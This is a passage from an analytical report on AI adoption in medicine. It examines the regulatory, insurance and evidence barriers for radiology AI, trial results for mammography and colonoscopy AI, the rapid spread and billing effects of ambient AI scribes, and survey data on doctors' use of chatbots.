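More general models could eventually draft the whole report. MedGemma 1.5, released in 2026, and RadFM are newer research models that learn from many kinds of medical image. RadFM also learns from clinical text. The main handicap for these models is a shortage of training data. RadFM learned from about 16 million scans paired with text, while OpenCLIP, a model for everyday pictures, learned from about 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The shortage is worst for three-dimensional scans such as CT and MRI, which take up much of a radiologist's time.

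Developers also have no standard test for comparing medical image models across specialties, so a model's high score is hard to interpret. Manual reviews by clinicians are becoming more common and are more informative, but they still don't measure how a model would perform in a radiologist's working day. Mousa's point about narrow tools could therefore soon be obsolete, but the point about hospitals having to retest everything still holds.

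### Who may sign the report

Under FDA rules, software that assists a doctor can take the 510(k) route, but a company selling software that works alone has to show that the software will reject any image it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products that have met this requirement. It can be used only for adults not already diagnosed with this damage, and it must stop and refer the patient if the photographs are poor.

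A hospital that found an autonomous reader it liked would face two more obstacles. Many malpractice policies cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". Medicare and Medicaid, which insure the old and the poor, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

These rules would keep a radiologist in place even if the software were better, so they are the clearest support for the normal technology view in this case. However, they don't stop radiologists from using AI as an assistant, so they can't explain why that use is patchy too. It is also hard to say how much the rules are limiting the use of AI now, because most tools cover only one finding each and no hospital could hand over its general reading to software even without the rules.

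Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, far more than one careless radiologist would. IDx-DR's manufacturer dealt with this by accepting liability for the software's errors when a clinic follows the instructions. Mousa also describes a regulatory barrier, the need for fresh approval whenever a developer retrains a model. That barrier is already lower, because the FDA now lets companies get planned updates approved in advance. About 10% of clearances in 2025 used this option.

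### How much of the job is reading

Mousa also cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software interpreted the images, radiologists could do more of this other work.

A reader of the essay objected that this average doesn't describe the radiologists people mean when they talk about replacement. Conversations with colleagues took only about 18% of the time. Much of the rest was teaching and interventional radiology, in which a doctor uses live images to guide a needle or catheter through the body. Many radiologists do neither. The study also counted meals as working time.

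The objection has become stronger since 2012. Half of radiologists did no interventional work in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Many also work from home. In the job listings that Carey describes, 49.3% of the openings at radiology groups owned by private equity were fully remote, compared with 12.8% at hospital systems. A remote radiologist can call a surgeon, but can't supervise a scan from the next room or insert a catheter.

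Private equity groups have a strong incentive to cut labour costs, yet roughly 430 of their 870 job listings in the first quarter of 2026 were for remote positions. Remote radiologists mainly read images, so the rest of the job can't explain the demand for them. The most likely reasons are that software can't yet produce a complete and reliable report, and that insurers wouldn't pay for one without a doctor's signature.

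### Faster reading and more scans

The last explanation is that when reading scans takes less effort, more scans get done. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where something takes less effort to produce and people want so much more of it that total effort rises. Radiology went through a similar change in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. For emergency patients who went home, the typical time to get an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital.

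Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became common. Mousa notes that no radiologists lost their jobs. Employment holds up only if the number of scans grows at least as fast as the number each radiologist can read. With a 98% gain in productivity on CT, a hospital needs almost twice as many CT scans to keep the same radiologists busy with them. New and faster scanners arrived in the same years, so quicker reading was not the only cause of the growth.

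The argument is still mostly a prediction for AI, because it isn't clear that AI has made reading much faster. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that "it adds complexity, it adds work".

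Software that drafts the report looks more promising. Rad AI, whose software writes the concluding section from a radiologist's dictation, says it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. That would let a radiologist read about 12% more in the same time. The time saving is the company's own figure, not the result of a controlled trial. Its co-founder Jeff Chang is also the source of the estimate that reporting used to take up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day.

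Even if every radiologist in the country had gained that hour, the extra time would account for only about half of the 25% rise in caseloads since 2018. The rise has other causes. Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and emergency doctors order scans to save time and to protect themselves against lawsuits. AI may also have contributed by making images cheaper and faster to produce, as Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests. Such software adds to radiologists' workload without helping them read the images.

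### What employment figures leave out

The switch from film to digital images shows that employment can be a misleading measure of diffusion. Digital imaging spread through the whole field and changed radiologists' daily work, but someone looking only at the number of radiologists would have missed it. Similarly, spreadsheets took over much of accountants' routine arithmetic while accountants moved into advisory work.

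A shortage of radiologists makes employment figures even less informative. In an American survey published in January 2025, 67% of radiologists said their practices were understaffed, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey*. If AI saved each of them an hour a day, most practices would presumably use the time to clear their backlog rather than cut jobs.

Gans draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same figures: radiologists were supposed to be an early warning of what AI would do to jobs, and they are doing well, so people in other jobs can feel safer. But radiologists have spent a decade with narrow tools that many of them don't use, so their prosperity is weak evidence of what would happen if software could write a full report and hospitals were free to rely on it. Tracking the spread of AI in radiology would require knowing what share of scans radiologists read with its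 help, and that share can't be calculated from billing codes or surveys of "any use".

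## Mammography and colonoscopy: trial evidence with uneven uptake

Researchers have run large randomised trials of AI that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, and dozens of trials of AI that points out polyps during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Hospitals therefore can't explain slow uptake of these two kinds of software by saying that nobody has tested the product properly, as they often can with other AI in radiology. Clinics that still hold back are either missing out on a benefit or waiting to learn something the trials didn't measure.

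### What the Swedish trial found

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Fewer than 1% of British mammograms show signs of cancer, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua. Radiologists therefore spend most of their time reading mammograms that show no signs of cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a program that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two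 read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked as suspicious.

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and a woman who is then treated for it is harmed by the screening. Researchers therefore also count *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. If AI catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

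Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. This is good evidence that the software can replace much of the second reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but not yet that it prevents them.

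The trial's other main result was a rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, from 73.8% to 80.5%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. But sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up afterwards. The rest of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, or might never have caused harm.

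*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more optimistic. It points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This is reasonable, though some small invasive cancers are also harmless. Counting deaths would settle the question but takes many years, which is the reason a quotation in the Taipei Times (2026) gives for using interval cancers as a substitute. None of MASAI's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

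### Everyday use in Germany

PRAIM, a German study, is larger and closer to ordinary practice, but its evidence is weaker because it did not randomly assign women to groups. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI program called Vara. It tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but Vara rated it highly suspicious, the program showed where the problem might be and prompted the radiologist to look again.

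After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with Vara and 5.7 without, and called back about the same number of women for more tests in both groups. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The rise in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant. Data on interval cancers are still to come.

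The adjustment also matters a lot. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, so the raw detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues checked their correction in several ways and it held up, but some of them worked for Vara, and a randomised trial wouldn't have needed the correction.

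Radiologists switched for practical reasons. The old software could zoom in on all four images at once, which Vara's viewer could not do at first. Their annotations also didn't display properly in a colleague's software when they met to discuss a suspicious case. So some radiologists stopped using the AI for difficult images, where a second opinion was most useful.

### Copenhagen started before the results

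The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, has used Transpara routinely since 18 November 2021, when MASAI was still recruiting. Vejborg, who runs the region's screening programme, says in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026) that buying and installing it took three months.

The region relied on a simulation with 114,421 past screening examinations. If software alone had handled the lowest-risk ones, the programme would have caught 69.7% of cancers instead of 70.8%, with a quarter fewer false alarms. With no radiologists at all, the software would have raised 5,825 false alarms instead of 2,107 to catch as many cancers as the radiologists had. In practice, the region kept one radiologist on every low-risk mammogram and two on the others.

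The main goal of using AI was to save radiologists' time without lowering quality, which requires less evidence than a claim to save lives. Reading workload fell by a third. The share of women called back fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, and the cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. These figures compare two periods, however, and women in the later one seem to have gone longer since their last mammogram, which gives cancers more time to grow. Vejborg still lists interval cancers as what to measure next.

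Vejborg also warns that one follow-up examination takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings, so extra recalls could cancel out the savings. In MASAI's interim analysis, there were about two more recalls per 1,000 women, which by that estimate would take as much time as 60 to 100 readings, but the software saved nearly 900 readings.

Other programmes have been slower:

- Norway is running its own randomised trial of Transpara, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. It began recruiting in November 2024, needs about 140,000 women, and belongs to a project that runs until 2033.
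- Germany's binding national guideline still requires two radiologists. Christiane Kuhl, who directs radiology at Aachen University Hospital, told AuntMinnieEurope that using AI for interpretation is "not encouraged".
- Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).
- The United Kingdom has just started a trial called EDITH, with a planned 660,000 women.

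Transpara's history shows how far apart the dates can be for a single tool.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers find it about as accurate as the average of 101 radiologists on stored images |
| January 2021 | Lång and colleagues publish a test on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers |
| April 2021 | MASAI starts recruiting |
| November 2021 | Routine use starts in the Copenhagen region |
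| December 2022 | MASAI stops recruiting |
| November 2024 | Norway starts its own trial |
| January 2026 | MASAI's interval cancer results appear |

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues reported the 2021 test in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021). One co-author was from the company that makes Transpara.

The main trial result came about seven years after an accurate system was available, while routine use in one region began after just over two. Much of the wait for the trial result was unavoidable. The researchers took 20 months to recruit enough women, then had to wait up to two years for interval cancers to appear, however good the software was. By then the software had changed. MASAI tested version 1.7, and Copenhagen now uses version 2.1. On Norwegian images, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening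 had caught, up from 87.1% with the older version, but did no better on interval cancers.

### More polyps, but fewer cancers?

There have been even more trials of AI for colonoscopy, but the case for adopting it is weaker. The software analyzes the camera feed and flags possible adenomas, benign growths that sometimes turn into bowel cancer. Doctors judge a colonoscopist by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the colonoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

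AI clearly raises this rate. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The cardiologist Eric Topol counts 44 randomised trials that consistently show an advantage for AI.

But in the first of those trials most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. Few of these ever become cancer, and a doctor who finds one usually removes it and may ask the patient to come back sooner. Neither trial measured whether fewer people got bowel cancer or died of it.

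The adenoma detection rate may be a better measure of doctors than of AI. Patients of doctors with high rates tend to get less bowel cancer later, but this may be because those doctors are more thorough and so find more of the large or flat growths as well. Software that mainly adds tiny polyps could raise the rate without preventing as many cancers.

In 2025, a panel convened by the medical journal BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. Both weighed an uncertain reduction in cancer against the burden of more follow-up colonoscopies. They already accepted that the software finds more polyps, so more trials showing this would be unlikely to change their minds.

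A Polish study published the same year found that after clinics began using AI routinely, doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies *without* AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors may have come to rely on the software and so missed more when it was off. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because it is a single before-and-after comparison. For example, the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have been different once AI was available. Even if the effect is real, a clinic that always uses the software might still find more adenomas than it would without it. The finding is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep the software out of clinics, though it does justify a better study.

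### Is proven imaging AI being neglected?

In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* (2026), Topol complains that doctors and patients have taken up chatbots on thin evidence, while AI for medical images, which researchers have studied for a decade, is "essentially disregarded". Topol's examples include mammograms, colonoscopies, CT scans and photographs of the retina.

The complaint that medicine has been slow to adopt AI is largely fair for mammography. In MASAI, a large randomised trial in actual patient care, AI-supported reading did at least as well as standard reading on every main measure, with far less work for radiologists. However, standard reading in the trial meant reading by two radiologists. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how much AI would help there, or whether it would save any time.

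Topol's case for colonoscopy is weaker, because the argument for restraint isn't about how many polyps the software finds. His complaint also doesn't distinguish much between detecting a disease and helping the patient. He cites software that spotted 73% of hidden pancreatic cancers on scans, compared with 39% for radiologists, at a median of 475 days before the usual diagnosis. This could be very valuable, but someone still has to show that patients live longer and that the false alarms don't do too much harm. Software can also estimate a person's risk of more than 15 conditions from a retinal photograph for about a dollar, but for some, such as Alzheimer's disease, it isn't obvious what the patient should do with the result.

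Topol holds chatbots to a higher standard, asking for large prospective studies with independently judged health outcomes before doctors rely on them for diagnosis or treatment. Much imaging AI isn't proven by that standard either. Topol is right that payment problems and the lack of anyone to organise the rollout can hold back useful software, but it's a mistake to count all unused imaging AI as a missed opportunity.

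### Costly delay and justified delay

A delay is *harmful* when patients or health services go without a benefit that good evidence already supports. It is *justified* when people are waiting for information that could reasonably change their decision and someone is collecting that information. The same delay can be partly harmful and partly justified.

The UK's EDITH trial will test AI as a replacement for the second reader and as a way to decide how many experts should look at each mammogram, comparing each use with standard reading. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI is already as accurate as a human expert, so the trial isn't mainly about whether the software can read a mammogram. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), also lists recalls,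 costs, interval cancers and how well different companies' products work for different groups of women.

The UK can't simply take some of this evidence from Sweden. MASAI tested one product, and British women wait three years between mammograms, so a missed cancer has more time to grow. Local testing also turns up problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 stored British mammograms. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed so much.

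EDITH's late start is harder to defend. Pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny* reports that the government announced the trial on World Cancer Day in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* said it would start that April. The trial got ethics approval in November 2025 and was due to enrol its first women in May 2026. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that recruitment began in late November 2026, 19 months after the April start date. The researchers may have needed some of that time to prepare, but during the delay the trial produced no evidence on how patients fared.

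The harm from such a delay is hard to estimate. About 2.1 million British women are screened each year. If AI found one more cancer per 1,000, the smallest worthwhile difference in the EDITH trial, that would be about 2,100 more diagnoses a year. Nobody knows how many of those women would live longer as a result, and some would be treated for harmless disease. The saving in radiologists' time is more certain, and it matters because Britain is short of radiologists. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more of them.

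A randomised rollout also reduces the downside of waiting for evidence, because many women get AI-assisted screening while researchers collect data. In EDITH, two thirds of the women should get it, and in Norway's trial, half of the participants should. Programmes that are still "exploring" AI don't yet save time or collect this data.

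## AI note-taking: fast spread where software saves effort and raises revenue

Paul Lukac, the chief AI officer at UCLA Health, says in *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that American doctors often do two hours of paperwork for every hour of patient care. Ambient scribes are meant to do much of that writing. Most American hospitals that use Epic's record software had adopted one before the first randomised trial came out.

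### From conversation to note

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes how doctors used DAX Copilot, a scribe that Microsoft now sells. The doctor asks everyone in the room for permission to record, presses a button in a phone app and then talks to the patient as usual. After the recording stops, the software drafts the note, usually in less than a minute. The doctor then reviews the draft, which has the standard sections, such as the history of the illness, the examination and the plan.

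Speech recognition software first transcribes the conversation and labels who said what. An LLM then leaves out the small talk and rewrites the rest as a clinical note. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy, this way, and it writes the notes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no extra training, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Since a general-purpose model can do the hardest part, many companies could enter the market quickly. Axios' *3 takeaways from PHTI report on AI medical scribes* (2025) reports about 60 products in use and a rise in investment in the sector from $390 million in 2023 to $800 million in 2024.

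Scribes also usually avoid FDA regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, excludes administrative support software and some patient-record software from the definition of a medical device. A scribe that only drafts a note for a doctor to check generally fits these exclusions because it isn't meant to diagnose or treat patients. A scribe that also suggested diagnoses could lose the exemption.

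### Access and use

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of 2,174 American hospitals used some form of generative AI in 2024. By June 2025, nearly two thirds of hospitals with Epic's software had adopted an ambient scribe, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second leaves out hospitals with other record systems. But a later national study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that more hospitals used generative AI than older prediction tools, such as sepsis alerts. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used those prediction tools.

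Buying a scribe is also getting easier. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reports that Epic, which has 42% of the hospital market, released its own built-in scribe in February 2026. Epic's customers no longer need to connect another company's product to their records.

Doctors who have an AI scribe don't use it for every patient. One large academic health system gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025, and by the end of March they were using it for 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). Use was higher at MaineHealth, at 70.3% of encounters, according to Stanford HAI. At UW Health in Wisconsin, 556 clinicians used a scribe for 64.2% of the notes for which it was suitable, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized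 Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

Doctors with scribes use them in a fifth to two thirds of visits, and part of this range probably reflects the kind of work. Axios reports that scribes do best in primary care, where much of a visit is conversation. The share of hospitals with a scribe therefore overstates how much note-writing has changed, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between adoption and intensity of use would suggest. Still, scribes have spread quickly for such a new tool.

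### Minutes saved

Hospitals themselves report large savings in time and effort. Sharp HealthCare, a Californian hospital group, cut note-writing *effort* by 83%, according to Stanford HAI's chapter. The chapter's highlights restate this as "up to 83% less time", which is a different claim. At Jefferson Health, users completed patients' charts up to 39% faster and did up to 16.6% less work after hours (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*).

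Studies with a comparison group have found smaller savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the largest, which compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians across five American hospitals. The two randomised trials took place at UCLA and in Wisconsin.

| Where | Kind of evidence | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare | Hospital's own report | 83% less note-writing effort |
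| Northwestern Medicine, frequent users | Hospital's own report | 24% less documentation time |
| MaineHealth | Hospital's own report | 23% less time on notes |
| Five hospitals | Users compared with non-users | 16 minutes a day (10%) |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | Randomised trial | About 20 minutes a day |
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomised trial | 9.5% less time per note |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Randomised trial | 1.7%, not statistically significant |

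In a two-month trial that began in November 2024, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, which is 41 seconds faster. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so a hospital that only compared its doctors before and after adopting Nabla would have estimated nearly twice the real effect.

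The difference of 23 seconds per visit amounts to less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. However, that average covers all visits, and physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of them, so the saving per recorded visit may well be larger. In the five-hospital study, clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time as users overall. Only 32% of users used one that often, and their work may have been the best suited to it.

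The Wisconsin trial gave 66 clinicians Abridge's scribe in three waves. The order was random, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. All the clinicians had agreed to use the scribe, and the median clinician used it for 71% of notes, which may explain why the saving was larger than at UCLA. After removing a few extreme values, Afshar and Baumann put the saving at 0.34 hours a day, or about 20 minutes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* rounds this up to 30 minutes.

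Doctors' own estimates are less reliable. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most participants thought they were saving hours of work outside their normal schedule each week. The software's logs showed that even frequent users spent only 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour less in a five-day week.

### Less burnout, some errors

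Burnout seems to fall by more than one would expect from the minutes saved. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% compared with the control group, though Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm this. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but the study had no control group. The pilot with the 13.6-minute figure found no significant change in burnout.

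All of these results come from questionnaires, and the clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. But a scribe can also make a visit less tiring without making it much shorter, since the doctor no longer has to listen, remember and type at once. Rebecca Mishuris, who led the five-hospital study with colleagues in San Francisco, thinks the time savings are too small to fully explain the fall in burnout that earlier studies found. In Wisconsin, researchers interviewed ten clinicians afterwards, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software.

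UCLA physicians reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Omissions are easy to miss because the doctor has to remember what should be there. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that hard-to-detect errors could lead to medical mistakes and lawsuits. So far this risk hasn't stopped hospitals from buying scribes, perhaps because a doctor still checks every note.

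### A fuller note pays better

American doctors bill most office visits on a scale that goes up to level 5, and insurers pay more for more complex visits. Insurers judge complexity largely from the doctor's note. A doctor who discusses three of a patient's conditions but writes down only one may have to bill at a lower level, while an AI scribe is likely to record all three. Many AI scribes also suggest billing codes.

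In April 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, reported in *Administrative AI* (2026) that one health system had gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month. PHTI explained that level 4 visits by established patients rose 7% and level 5 visits rose 5% after the system introduced a scribe. PHTI drew attention to the revenue figure again in October, and Bruce's *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (2026) covered it.

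PHTI took the figure of $1,004 a month, or about $12,000 a year, from a KLAS Research report on the returns from one scribe, Suki. Suki's maker hosts the report on its website, and vendors have good reason to publicise their most successful customers, so the figure is a poor guide to the typical gain. A study at the University of California, San Francisco found a gain of roughly $3,000 a year per physician, according to Advisory Board (2026). The five-hospital study found $167 a month, or $2,000 a year, from seeing slightly more patients. An earlier PHTI report found that billing had risen at two health systems while others saw no effect, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*.

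Hospitals can also save on staff. At UW Health, the number of clinicians who had a human scribe listening remotely fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Insurers don't pay for this saving, as they do for extra billing.

### Insurers against billing companies

Insurers believe AI scribes are raising their costs. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, estimates that AI billing tools added about $942 million to its costs over two years (LaPointe 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). These tools include software that assigns billing codes, so scribes account for only part of the increase. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, nearly 70% of health plans ranked AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising their costs (Olsen 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing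 healthcare costs higher*).

Insurers have an interest in saying this, but their opponents seem to agree about the direction of the effect. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's director, says investors, insurers and healthcare providers all told her in private that scribes were raising "coding intensity", meaning that doctors bill for more complex visits and diagnoses.

People disagree about whether the higher bills are justified. Companies that sell the tools say that doctors have under-documented their work for years and that AI is correcting this. They blame the billing system for the extra cost. The Wisconsin trial gives them some support. Professional coders scored how well the diagnosis codes in 6,110 notes complied with coding rules. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. The scores did not cover the level at which doctors billed the visit.

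The Blue Cross association's main argument is that spending rose without the matching rise in treatment it would expect if patients really were sicker. This doesn't refute the vendors, who need only claim that the old notes made patients look healthier than they were. Bills would then rise while treatment stayed the same, just as they would if the software were exaggerating. An independent audit comparing the recordings with the final bills could distinguish between the two explanations.

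Even perfectly accurate coding would be expensive, though. PHTI points out that more complete notes raise spending unless someone lowers prices, and patients pay through higher premiums and their share of the bill. Some of the extra money could do good by going to doctors with sicker patients, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Who gains

Neither randomised trial measured patients' health. Wisconsin researchers interviewed patients, who said their clinicians were more attentive and their notes were easier to follow. But the researchers invited 856 people and interviewed only 20, who may have been unusually interested. Patients may value more attention even if it doesn't improve their health, and less exhausted doctors may make fewer mistakes or stay in the profession longer. These benefits are plausible but still need measuring.

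The AI Futures Project blames medicine's slow uptake on the meetings, contracts and installation that hospital software requires, but scribes required those steps too and still reached most Epic hospitals within a few years. Their spread also complicates the normal technology view, because it shows that institutions can move fast when the people who decide on a purchase benefit from it. Doctors get relief from a task they dislike, and hospitals can earn more under existing payment rules. Scribes also avoid a step that many imaging tools require, which is getting an insurer to agree to pay for them.

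Many insurers are now pushing back by identifying doctors who bill for unusually many level 4 and 5 visits and paying them for one level lower. Advisory Board puts the average difference at $50 per visit. Doctors and state legislators have objected, and several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies. PHTI warns that these cuts may fall hardest on providers without AI tools, many of them small, rural or independent, which never had the extra revenue. These providers would then have a financial reason to buy a scribe even if it did nothing for their patients. The AI Futures Project's rule that the most aggressive adopters set the pace fits billing much better than the rest of medicine, because one hospital's adoption of AI for billing can cost another money.

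## Chatbots used by doctors and patients: mass use ahead of evidence

Hospitals had to buy AI scribes, but doctors and patients can open a chatbot on their phones without asking anyone, so use has spread very quickly. The benefit to patients is much less clear. In the large randomised trial that comes closest to testing this, patients whose clinicians had help from an LLM did not recover significantly more often.

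### Counting the doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed doctors about AI three times. Its headline figures for AI use were 38% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 81% in 2026. AMA's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) describes the 81% as doctors who "use AI in their practices".

In the full survey report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors picked at least one use of AI from a list. The AMA's 81% figure for "any awareness or use" also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 66% for 2024 includes 18% who were unsure, although Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, reported the full 66% as users. The 2023 questionnaire didn't offer "unsure" as an answer.

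Without the unsure doctors, the figures are 38%, 48% and 72%. The share of doctors who could name something they used AI for rose by 10 points and then by 24, whereas the headline figures suggest that growth was fastest before 2024 and then slowed. The AMA warns that the years aren't strictly comparable, partly because the 2026 list had 17 uses instead of 15.

Topol describes the 72% as the share of doctors using *generative* AI, but the AMA asked about AI of any kind. A radiologist whose only AI tool flags possible strokes would count toward the 72%.

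Other surveys also show a steep rise. EMARKETER's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age* reports a survey of 3,151 American doctors by Doximity, an online network for the profession. It found that 63% used AI in their clinical practice, up from 47% a year earlier, and that 74% of those users, or nearly half of all the doctors surveyed, used it daily. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 74% of doctors use AI at work at least weekly, up from 38% in 2025. Doximity and Wolters Kluwer both sell products to doctors, and their surveys may reach those who are keener on AI. Estimates also vary a lot, and in Verasight's poll from the summer of 2025, 54% used no AI.

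### Looking things up more than diagnosing

The AMA's figures for individual tasks are more informative than the total.

| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 8% | 12% | 28% |
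| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Narayanan and Kapoor relied on the 12% figure when they argued that few doctors use AI for a second opinion. The share has since grown to 17%, which is still about one doctor in six. Among doctors who considered diagnostic help relevant to their work, 45% were using it or planned to by the end of 2026.

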